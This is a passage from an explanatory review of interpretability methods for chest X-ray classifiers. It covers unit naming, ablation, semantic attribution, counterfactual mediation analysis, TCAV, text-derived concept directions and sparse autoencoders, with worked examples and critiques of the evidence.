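The test also shows that a unit with a confirmed name can be active on many images that lack the named object. In the separate set, the "crosswalk" unit was active on 95% of the crosswalk images and 23% of the others. The "fence" unit was active on every fence image, but also on 79% of the others.

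Automatic names can also be vague because several units can get the same one. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (2024), which used concept induction on an earlier set of scenes, also ran CLIP-Dissect on the same 64 units and got only 22 different names. Units that share a name may detect the same thing, or they may differ in ways that the available words can't express.

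A version of concept induction for chest X-rays could use the finding labels that software extracts from reports, with a medical ontology in place of Wikipedia. It would not need outlined findings, but errors in the labels would carry over to the unit names. Like CLIP-Dissect, it would also have trouble distinguishing findings that usually occur together, unless the collection included enough films that show each of them alone.

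## Does the diagnosis depend on the named units?

A unit's name describes what makes the unit respond. The response affects a diagnosis only through the weights between the unit and the output, but IoU is calculated from the feature map and the outlines, without those weights. A unit can therefore be correctly named "consolidation" and still have no effect on any predicted probability.

Suppose a unit in the last layer of a DenseNet-121 detects consolidation perfectly, and its feature map has a mean of 2 on one film. If its weight is 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, it adds 1.2 to the pneumonia total but only 0.02 to the cardiomegaly total, which can shift the probability of cardiomegaly by at most half a percentage point. Even a unit with a large weight may have no net influence. If a second unit responds equally to the same white patches and has a weight of −0.6 for pneumonia,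 the two cancel, and consolidation has no effect on the pneumonia total although both units detect it.

Training does little to remove detectors that the diagnosis doesn't use, because they don't increase the classifier's error. Khakzar and colleagues also trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights.

### Muting units in scene classifiers

A simple test is to mute a unit and see what the network can no longer do. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They muted units in the last convolutional layer, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. The four units whose muting most reduced its ability to recognize ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and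 trees.

| Units left active | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on different ones, so they didn't pick units that only happened to matter on the test photographs. The ski resort result is typical. On average, muting the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 instead lowered it by 3.6 points.

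Bau and colleagues selected the units by the damage and looked at the names afterwards, which limits what this shows about names. They found that units with a large effect on ski resorts have names that make sense for ski resorts, but a unit named "snow" could still be one of the 492 that hardly matter. However, they also found that units important for many scenes matched their concepts better than units important for one scene or none.

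Overall accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a unit matters, because it can hide large losses in individual classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) muted a single unit that responds to beds in another scene network, an AlexNet. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Earlier researchers had found that units selective for one class matter little to overall accuracy, and had warned that studying such units may be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding, but their results by class are evidence against the warning. Muting any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. Muting the ten most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by over 40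 points on average, while muting random units changed almost nothing.

The same dilution would occur in a chest classifier. If muting a unit lowered the AUC for pneumonia by 0.14 and did not change the AUCs for the other 13 findings, the mean AUC would fall by only 0.01.

A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one. When several units carry the same information, muting one may change few answers even though the network depends on that information.

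### Semantic attribution

Muting over a whole test set shows how much a unit matters on average. Khakzar and colleagues wanted an explanation for each film, and they call their method *semantic attribution*:

1. Calculate how much each activation in a layer contributes to the network's output for the film.
2. Add up the absolute values of these contributions over each feature map. The result is the unit's contribution.
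3. Take the units with the largest contributions and report their Network Dissection names, if they have any.

The first step uses integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed this method for inputs such as pixels. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, moves to the real image in a straight line, and averages the gradients along the way. Khakzar and colleagues apply it to activations, with zero as the baseline. In the notation used so far, where $z$ is the output, the contribution of one activation is

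$$s_k(i,j) = f_k(i,j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(i,j)}\bigg|_{\alpha f}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations grow from zero to their actual values.

The path matters because the gradient at the end point alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, which would suggest that $x$ had no influence. The average gradient over the path from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the integrated gradient is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in output. They proved that this equality holds in general, so if all the activations of a layer grow together, their signed contributions add up to the difference between the output for the film and the output at the baseline.

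For feature maps that feed straight into average pooling and a linear output, the integral disappears. The gradient is $w_{c,k}/49$ everywhere on the path, so

$$s_k(i,j) = \frac{w_{c,k}\,f_k(i,j)}{49}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} s_k(i,j) = w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k$$

The unit's contribution is its weight times its mean activation, which is its term in the sum for $z_c$. Setting the unit's activation to zero would lower $z_c$ by that amount. Class activation mapping adds up the same products over all units, while semantic attribution keeps them separate.

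In earlier layers, the division of credit is partly a convention. Suppose a later unit outputs the smaller of two activations, which are 1 and 3 on some film. The first activation is always the smaller one on the straight path from zero, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit for the output of 1. Another method, from economics, gives each activation half, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two methods is somewhat subjective. Muting either activation reduces the output to zero, so by that measure each one gets full credit.

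The strength of a unit's response is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, muted units in an object-recognition network one at a time on 100 photographs. A unit's activation barely correlated with the resulting drop in the score (0.07), while the gradient times the activation correlated strongly (0.92). They point out that muting a single unit is almost the same calculation as gradient times activation, so this test favors that measure. Their own measure, which extends integrated gradients to internal units, reached 0.79. When they used it to choose which units to mute, muting an average of 3.7 units was enough to change the network's answer.

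### What the absolute values hide

Khakzar and colleagues take absolute values so that units with a strong negative contribution also count, but the explanation then no longer shows whether a unit raised or lowered the score. The example below uses invented numbers for two units of a network that predicts COVID-19 severity.

| Unit's name | Weight | Mean activation | Signed contribution | Absolute contribution |
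|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.8 | 2.0 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| Left lung | −1.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

Semantic attribution would rank "left lung" first. A reader would probably assume that disease in the left lung raised the severity score, but the unit lowered it, perhaps because it responds to clear lung. The two units' absolute contributions add up to 3.4, although together they change the score by only −0.2.

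In earlier layers, a unit's contributions can also differ in sign within one map. A unit that adds 5 in one place and subtracts 5 in another has no net effect but gets a contribution of 10. Ranking units by the size of the signed sum, and printing the sign beside the name, would avoid both problems.

### Consolidation in severe COVID-19

Khakzar and colleagues tried semantic attribution on a network initialized with CheXpert weights and then trained to predict the global BrixIA score with a weighted loss. In each of the few films they show of patients with severe COVID-19, the unit that contributes most to the severity score is a consolidation detector. They conclude that consolidation is the concept most related to severe scores.

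This is medically plausible, given how radiologists assign BrixIA scores, but the evidence is thin. A few examples can't establish how often a consolidation unit ranks first on severe films, and there is no comparison with mild ones. The same unit could also rank first on mild films, for instance if it has a large weight and responds a little to every lung. Weighting the loss had also given these networks more consolidation detectors, which makes it more likely that one of them ranks first. The name "consolidation" is also based on only 32 outlined films.

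The BrixIA set is large enough for a proper test. Researchers could count how often a consolidation unit comes first at each level of severity, then mute all the consolidation units together and check whether the predictions fall more for severe films than for mild ones.

### Finding the units behind a phrase in a report

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, start from a concept rather than a unit. They look for the group of units that represents the concept in a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR, then change that group's activations to see how this affects the diagnosis.

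The concepts are phrases that radiologists often use to describe the labelled findings, such as "blunt costophrenic angle" for the rounded corner that an effusion leaves at the base of the lung. The CheXpert labeller searches the reports for each phrase and records whether the mention is positive or negative. This requires no outlining, and the vocabulary is wider than in the two outlined sets, neither of which includes the costophrenic angles.

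For each concept $m$, Singla and colleagues train a small classifier that predicts the mention from a layer's activations. They use lasso regression:

$$\min_{\beta_m}\ \sum_n \ell\big(\sigma(\beta_m^{\top} a_n),\, r_{n,m}\big) + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_{m,k}|$$

Here $a_n$ holds the layer's activations on film $n$, $r_{n,m}$ is 1 if the report mentions the concept as present and 0 for the comparison films, and $\ell$ is the same kind of loss used to train the network. They tried $a_n$ with every activation in the layer and with only the maximum of each feature map. The last term penalizes each nonzero weight. A unit that improves the prediction by less than this penalty gets a weight of exactly zero, and the units that remain are the concept's units. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty, $\lambda$.

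They repeated this for the outputs of the second, third and fourth dense blocks, and those of the third block consistently predicted the concepts best. Some of the selected units respond to recognisable places. Those for the heart's outline respond to different parts of the heart and its border with the lung, and those for a blunt costophrenic angle respond to the lower part of the lungs.

When two units carry nearly the same information, lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, so a concept's group may leave out units that the network relies on just as much.

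### Swapping units between two versions of a film

A group of units that predicts a phrase may still have no effect on the diagnosis, so Singla and colleagues test its influence with *counterfactual* films. These are copies of real films, altered so that the classifier reverses its answer. For a film with an effusion, the copy should show the same patient without the fluid. A generative adversarial network produces these copies. One part generates the altered film, another is trained to distinguish generated films from real ones, and the classifier's output guides the changes.

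The test then mixes activations from the two films. Let $V(x)$ be the activations of the concept's units on film $x$, and $R(x)$ those of all the other units in the layer. The rest of the network, $\Phi$, turns them into a score, so $f(x) = \Phi(V(x), R(x))$. With $x'$ as the counterfactual film, the three effects are

$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x')}{f(x)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi(V(x),\, R(x'))}{f(x)} - 1\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi(V(x'),\, R(x))}{f(x)} - 1\right]$$

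where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over films. For the indirect effect, only the concept's units take their values from the counterfactual film. It measures how much of the change passes through the concept. For the direct effect, the concept's units keep their original values and everything else changes. Statisticians call this kind of calculation mediation analysis.

Take an invented film with an effusion and a score of 0.90.

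| Concept's units | Other units | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.90 | – |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.03 | Total: 0.03/0.90 − 1 = −0.97 |
| Counterfactual | Original | 0.60 | Indirect: 0.60/0.90 − 1 = −0.33 |
| Original | Counterfactual | 0.20 | Direct: 0.20/0.90 − 1 = −0.78 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to −1.11, more than the total, so the diagnosis can't be split into a third that runs through the concept and a remainder that runs elsewhere. Swapping the concept's units lowers the score by 0.30 when the other units still have their original values, but by only 0.17 (from 0.20 to 0.03) when the others have already changed. Both numbers measure the effect of the same units, and neither is more correct.

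Most of the mismatch in this example comes from the sigmoid, which compresses scores near 0 and 1. In the total that goes into the sigmoid, the full change is −5.67, the indirect part is −1.79 and the direct part is −3.58. The two parts add up to −5.38 (before rounding), and the remaining gap of about 0.30 comes from interactions in the later layers. There would be no gap for the last feature maps, because the total is a plain sum over their units.

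### What the swaps showed

The total effects were 0.97 for cardiomegaly, 0.89 for pleural effusion and 0.96 for edema. The formula gives a negative number when a score falls, so these positive values are presumably the sizes of the falls. They can hardly be rises, because a score that rose from 0.03 to 0.90 would give an effect of 29. A fall of 0.97 leaves 3% of the original score, so the generated films change the classifier's answer. This is a result about the generator, because the total effects would be just as large if the network used none of the concepts on the list.

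The evidence about concepts comes from the indirect effects, which were large for all concepts in the third dense block. In each of the three layers, swapping every unit would reproduce the total effect, because everything the later layers receive passes through that layer. A large indirect effect in the third block therefore means that the selected group of units accounts for much of the change there. The size of the group could explain part of this, since swapping many units usually has more effect than swapping a few. But randomly chosen units had little effect, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

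Singla and colleagues then ranked the concepts by their indirect effects. For each of the three diagnoses, the top-ranked concepts were ones that clinicians associate with it. The team compared this ranking with one from TCAV, an older method based on concept directions, which the next section explains. Both methods gave the same top ten concepts in a different order, and the same top three apart from minor differences in rank. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods learn the concepts from the same report labels and would share any mistakes in them.

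Finally, they built a readable stand-in for the network, a shallow decision tree trained to predict the network's diagnosis of each film from the outputs of the concept classifiers. When they added concepts in order of rank, the tree's recall (the share of positive films it finds) rose and then fell, as less relevant concepts added noise. That fits the ranking, but recall is a lenient measure, because a tree that called every film positive would have 100% recall. Like the edited rules in the last section, the tree imitates the network's answers but may reach them in a different way.

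The swaps are still better evidence than the severe COVID-19 films, because Singla and colleagues changed the activations and measured the effect over many films. However, they tested groups of units, so the results don't show that any single named unit is important.

### Whether the counterfactual films are realistic

If the generator removes only an effusion, the change in the units reflects the effusion. If it also erases a pacemaker, the units that respond to pacemakers change too, and the total effect includes any influence those units have on the network's output.

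Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, measured this problem in a later version of the generator. The generator's altered films moved the classifier's score by more than 0.8 in 91% of cases for cardiomegaly, 97% for effusion and 98% for edema. But when the original film showed a pacemaker, a detector found one in only 52% of the altered films. For other hardware, the figure was 63%. Without a loss term they had added to preserve such objects, the figures were 40% for pacemakers and 32% for other hardware. The study of concepts used the earlier generator, which lacked this term, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to its films. The detector is right only about 80% of the time, so it may have missed some pacemakers that were still there.

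A generator that makes more realistic films can be worse at reversing the classifier's diagnosis. Singla, Eslami and colleagues compared their generator with CycleGAN, which translates between normal and abnormal films without using the classifier. CycleGAN's films were closer to real ones by a standard measure, but only 43% to 57% of them reversed the classifier's decision.

Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that generated films are prone to irrelevant changes, particularly when the classifier is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often it is right. The review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes realistic and clinically relevant counterfactual images as hard to produce.

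### Units that serve several concepts

Singla and colleagues report that the same unit can be relevant to more than one concept. When it is, the indirect effect of one concept includes effects that belong to another.

Suppose the group for "enlarged heart" contains units 1, 2 and 3, and the group for "pacemaker" contains units 3 and 4. If unit 3 alone produces most of the fall in the cardiomegaly score, both concepts will have a large indirect effect, and the calculation can't show which of them the network relies on. Comparing these groups with random ones doesn't help, because random groups will rarely include unit 3.

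Labels from reports make such overlaps likely. Radiologists mention a blunt costophrenic angle mostly when they see fluid, so lasso could fill the "blunt costophrenic angle" group with units that respond to fluid anywhere in the chest. Swapping only the units that no other concept shares would help check for this. If the effect mostly disappears, the ranking is weak evidence about that concept in particular.

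### Activation mixes that no film produces

The swaps feed the later layers a mixture of activations from two films. The concept's units may signal a sharp costophrenic angle while the other units still signal a large effusion, a combination that real films may never have produced in the network. The network's response may therefore not reflect how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that these mixtures are hard to avoid. In their simplest example, a layer has two units, and natural inputs produce every pair of activations inside a circle of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one input produces $(r, 0)$ and another produces $(0, r)$. Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle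 because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They prove that swapping single units will eventually produce such points unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the units. The three common intervention methods they examined all moved the activations away from their natural range.

Leaving that range doesn't undermine the conclusion if the later layers respond to the mixture as they would to a natural input. If the mixture instead activates a part of the network that is normally inactive, the score may fall as expected, but for a reason unrelated to how the network reads real films.

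Muting units carries the same risk. No photograph turns off 492 of the 512 units, so the 2.1% accuracy over all scenes may partly reflect an activation pattern that never occurred in training. The 77.7% accuracy for ski resorts is easier to accept, because an unnatural pattern is more likely to disrupt a correct classification than to produce one.

Swapping unit activations between two films creates a mixture that could activate later units that respond to neither film. In a DenseNet-121, this risk depends on the layer where the swap is made. A swap at the last feature maps can't activate any further units. But after the third dense block, where Singla and colleagues found the large indirect effects, there are another 16 layers, each with ReLU steps that an unusual mixture could activate. Researchers could check for this by listing the later units that respond to the mixture but to neither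 film, then repeating the swap with those units muted.

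## What if a finding is spread over many units, or one unit responds to several things?

Naming single units works best when each concept has a unit of its own. Singla and colleagues needed groups of units to represent phrases from radiology reports, and some of those units belonged to several groups. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Network Dissection can hide this because, when a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring one.

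### Three concepts in two units

One proposed cause of polysemantic units is that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has units. It can still do so if the concepts share units, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the later layers need three concepts. Consolidation adds 1 to $u_1$, pneumothorax adds 1 to $u_2$, and a pacemaker adds 1 to both. The later layers can recover the concepts with

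$$\text{consolidation} = \max(0,\,u_1-u_2), \quad \text{pneumothorax} = \max(0,\,u_2-u_1), \quad \text{pacemaker} = \max(0,\,u_1+u_2-1)$$

| What the film shows | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Consolidation | Pneumothorax | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consolidation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Consolidation and pneumothorax | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

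The last row is wrong because consolidation and pneumothorax together produce the same activations as a pacemaker. If each concept occurs independently on 5% of films, this mistake affects one film in 400. If each occurs on half of the films, it affects one in four. Sharing units therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare. The earlier example with the mixtures $a+e$ and $a+2e$ had as many units as concepts, so it lost no information.

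*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks in which the frequency of artificial features affected how neurons represented them. When each feature was present in 5% to 8% of the inputs, five neurons represented eight features, and all five responded to more than one feature. When features were more common, some neurons responded to only one. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

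Both kinds of neuron can exist in the same layer. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a network may give its most frequent or important features their own neurons, while the others share neurons. If chest classifiers do the same, this could help explain why Khakzar and colleagues found more detectors after weighting the loss. Weighting would increase the benefit of giving rare findings their own units. This is speculation, though, and a DenseNet-121 is far more complicated than a toy network with five neurons.

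### Mixing the units at random

If a mixture of units can represent a concept, single units may be no more meaningful than any other mixture. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They replaced the units' activations $f$ with $r = Qf$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. Each number in $r$ is a weighted sum of all 256 activations, with weights typically around 1/16 in size.

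A rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can recover the original activations by computing $Q^{\top}r$. The modified network can therefore give the same answer for every photograph. But Bau and colleagues found with Network Dissection that the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

This result supports examining single units, but random mixtures are a weak comparison. The test doesn't show that every concept has a unit, or that a unit represents its concept better than a mixture chosen for that concept would. Bau and colleagues say that a concept often lines up with a combination of several units.

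After the rotation, a fifth as many concepts still matched at least one direction, so some names can fit almost any direction. The number of detectors in a chest network would be easier to interpret alongside the number for random mixtures of the same units. This comparison requires no retraining.

### Fitting a direction to a concept

A single unit can be seen as a *concept direction*, or weighted combination of units, in which all the other units have a weight of zero. In the directions that Singla and colleagues fitted with lasso, most of them do. The standard method for fitting directions is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*:

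1. Collect images that show the concept, and random images for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction $v$.
4. For each image $x$ of the class under study, calculate how fast the score changes when the activations move slightly along $v$.
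5. Report the share of images for which the score rises.

With $a(x)$ for the layer's activations and $z_c$ for the total that goes into the sigmoid, the last two steps are

$$S(x) = \nabla z_c\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } c \text{ with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of images of class } c}$$

If moving along the consolidation direction raises the pneumonia score on 150 of 200 pneumonia films, the TCAV score is 0.75. The example images that define the concept can come from outside the training data and don't need outlines. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

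Any two sets of images produce some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Meaningless directions are a risk in the last layer of a DenseNet-121, where a direction has 50,176 weights and a few hundred films could be separated in many ways.

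The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, as they acknowledge. A concept that raises the class score by a trivial amount on every film has a TCAV score of 1. The measure is even cruder for a DenseNet's final feature maps. There the gradient with respect to unit $k$ is $w_{c,k}/49$ on every film, so $S(x)$ is the same for all films and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Researchers who want to rank concepts at that layer would have to compare the values of $S$ instead.

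Kim and colleagues also fitted a direction to photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. The direction had captured something that appears with executives in photographs but isn't part of the concept.

### Where concept directions go wrong

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such problems in *Explaining Explainability* using Elements, a set of artificial images they created. They controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object, and knew which of these properties a correct classifier had to use.

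Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV can give contradictory results in different layers. For one class in Elements, TCAV scored the concept "cross" as a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. They also measured how consistent the direction of a concept's influence was across the layers of a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, on a scale from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all layers the same). The mean score was 0.87, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest in those cases.

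Some disagreement between layers is to be expected. Two directions in different layers can provably have the same effect on every image only if the computation between those layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats each time the activations shift by exactly the first direction. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so Singla and colleagues' ranking of concepts in the third dense block might differ in another block.

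A direction can also represent several concepts at once, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red objects. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles of any colour, and it identified all 2,374 in the test set, so it probably didn't rely on red. But "red" still got a high TCAV score because its direction partly pointed towards triangles. Directions for mutually exclusive colours also tended to point away from each other, so the "red" direction also represented "not blue" and "not green".

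Many findings on chest films occur together. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and effusions, so a direction fitted to films with effusions could partly measure heart size. Choosing comparison films with enlarged hearts but no effusion would reduce this problem. In a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison images changed the directions considerably. Linear classifiers detected clinical features of skin lesions with only 50% to 65% accuracy when the comparison images were random, and 60% to 75% when experts had marked those images as lacking the feature. Accuracy was 80% to 90% for rulers, dark corners and other cues unrelated to the disease.

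Finally, a direction can depend on position, because TCAV gives each cell of a feature map its own weight. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the direction had large weights mainly on the left, and its TCAV score could differ from that of a direction for stripes on the right. A direction fitted to chest films with mostly right-sided effusions could likewise represent "effusion at the right base". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by calculating the length of the direction's weight vector in each cell and plotting the results as a map. Averaging each feature map before fitting the direction would prevent the dependence, but would also discard any real information about location.

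Nicolson and colleagues still suggest using concept directions, but fitting them in several layers, comparing the directions of related concepts, and plotting the weights by position.

### Directions from words

Collecting example films for every concept takes work, even if the films need no outlines. Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, avoid this with CoCoX, a method that takes the directions from CheXzero. CheXzero turns chest films and phrases into comparable vectors, as CLIP does for everyday images. They subtract the vector for "no finding" from the vector for a phrase containing each concept, then scale the difference to length 1. They took 174 concepts from PadChest, a Spanish collection of annotated chest films, and added suggestions from ChatGPT for a total of 192.

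These directions belong to CheXzero, not to the classifier under study. Sadashivaiah and colleagues therefore train two small networks on MIMIC-CXR films, $p_{\text{in}}$ to translate the classifier's internal vector into CheXzero's and $p_{\text{out}}$ to translate it back. For one film, with $f(x)$ as the internal vector and $g$ as the rest of the classifier, the altered prediction is

$$y = g\Big(p_{\text{out}}\big(p_{\text{in}}(f(x)) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big)$$

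where $c_i$ are the concept directions. The method adjusts the weights $w_i$ until the prediction changes, for example from "no finding" to cardiomegaly, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.

CoCoX was tested on three kinds of classifier, including a DenseNet-121, and the top concepts were compared with features that radiologists in an earlier study said they look for. The table gives the share of the radiologists' primary features that appeared among the top concepts for the DenseNet.

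| Diagnosis | Number of primary features | Found in the top 5 | Found in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Pleural effusion | 2 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Atelectasis | 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Five concepts picked at random from the 192 would include a given feature less than 3% of the time, so the matches aren't accidental. But they may reflect CheXzero more than the DenseNet, because CheXzero learned from radiology reports, in which "increased cardiothoracic ratio" and "cardiomegaly" mean nearly the same thing. Moving a film's vector towards one phrase will probably move it towards the other, whatever the DenseNet uses to detect an enlarged heart.

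Sadashivaiah and colleagues also added the disease's name to the list and found that it ranked first in 98% to 100% of cases. But they tested a classifier built directly on CheXzero, which needs no translation, so the result is weak evidence of how well the translation works for a DenseNet. A stricter test would be to train a DenseNet to rely on a known shortcut and check whether CoCoX names it.

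### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and CoCoX both require a list of concepts in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead looks for directions in the activations themselves, and the naming comes afterwards. It is a small second network that takes a layer's activations $x$, turns them into a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs $x$ from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

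Each entry of $h$ is a *sparse feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. If the directions could have any length, training could reduce the second penalty just by shrinking every $h_i$ and lengthening its direction to compensate. Common versions therefore fix the lengths or include them in the penalty.

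The penalty also makes active features too weak. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and should have a value of 3. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, $(3-h)^2+0.5h$ is smallest at $h=2.75$. The *top-k rule* avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $h$ for each input and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ features active per input across a batch, so a complicated film can use more features than a simple one.

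The three formulas for consolidation, pneumothorax and pacemaker already form a sparse autoencoder. They turn two activations into three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which reconstruct every row of the table exactly. But on the film with both consolidation and pneumothorax, the only active feature is "pacemaker", so exact reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right. The autoencoder receives only the activations, so it cannot distinguish films that the network represents identically.

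### What radiology studies have decomposed

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), by Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, describes SAE-Rad, a system that uses sparse autoencoders to write radiology reports. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), by Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, examines MAIRA-2, a language model that drafts reports from chest films. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), by Wesp, Holland and colleagues, studies two general image models. Of the four, only Tang and colleagues' CXR-LanIC decomposes a diagnostic classifier.

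| Study | Source of the activations | Images | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | One summary vector per film from a vision transformer | Chest X-rays | A language model reading radiology reports |
| Bouzid and colleagues | The middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model | Chest X-rays, with text | A language model reading text |
| Wesp and colleagues | Summary vectors from BiomedParse and DINOv3 | CT and MRI slices | A model that reads images and text |
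| Tang and colleagues | A classifier built on BiomedCLIP, an image-text model | Chest X-rays, with reports | Planned |

Most of these activations come from transformers, and none of the studies decomposed the feature maps of a convolutional chest X-ray classifier. The method could work on such a classifier too. Each cell of a DenseNet-121's final grid has 1,024 activations, and an autoencoder trained on those would give a map for every sparse feature. Abdulaal and colleagues cite an autoencoder trained on a convolutional network, InceptionV1.

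A summary vector, by contrast, has no grid. SAE-Rad's features can therefore be compared with reports but not directly with outlines on the film.

### How well the features can be named

SAE-Rad names a feature by finding the films that activate it most and having a language model look for what their reports have in common. For a new film, another language model combines the descriptions of all the active features into a report. Abdulaal and colleagues found that these reports were competitive on radiology measures with those of larger systems that take a lot of compute to train. But the descriptions depend on what radiologists wrote. If a feature responds to the hazy look of films taken with portable equipment, the reports might all mention intensive-care devices, and the language model would name the feature after a device.

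Bouzid and colleagues scored almost every feature they found. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, using BatchTopK with an average of 256 active features. The language model GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from 50 examples. A language model then predicted from the description alone whether the feature was active on 200 other examples, usually half active and half inactive.

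Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Even 0.75 is modest, because on a balanced test a judge that always answers "active" finds every active example and is right half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too general.

The best features included ones for chest tubes being placed or removed (0.96) and for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). Others concerned writing style, such as one for the word "however" (0.93). Features from a report-writing model reflect both what is on the film and how radiologists write about it. The naming procedure may also partly explain the low share of nameable features, since GPT-4o saw text but not the films.

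Wesp and colleagues had more success, but on an easier problem. Their 909,873 images were slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans of mostly normal anatomy, with no chest radiographs and no cases of disease. From both DINOv3 and BiomedParse, they took the 100 features that corresponded most cleanly to particular organs. An image-text model named each feature, then tried to pick its description from five options. It picked correctly for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. No radiologist checked the names, and features chosen for matching organs are likely to be easier to name than the rest.

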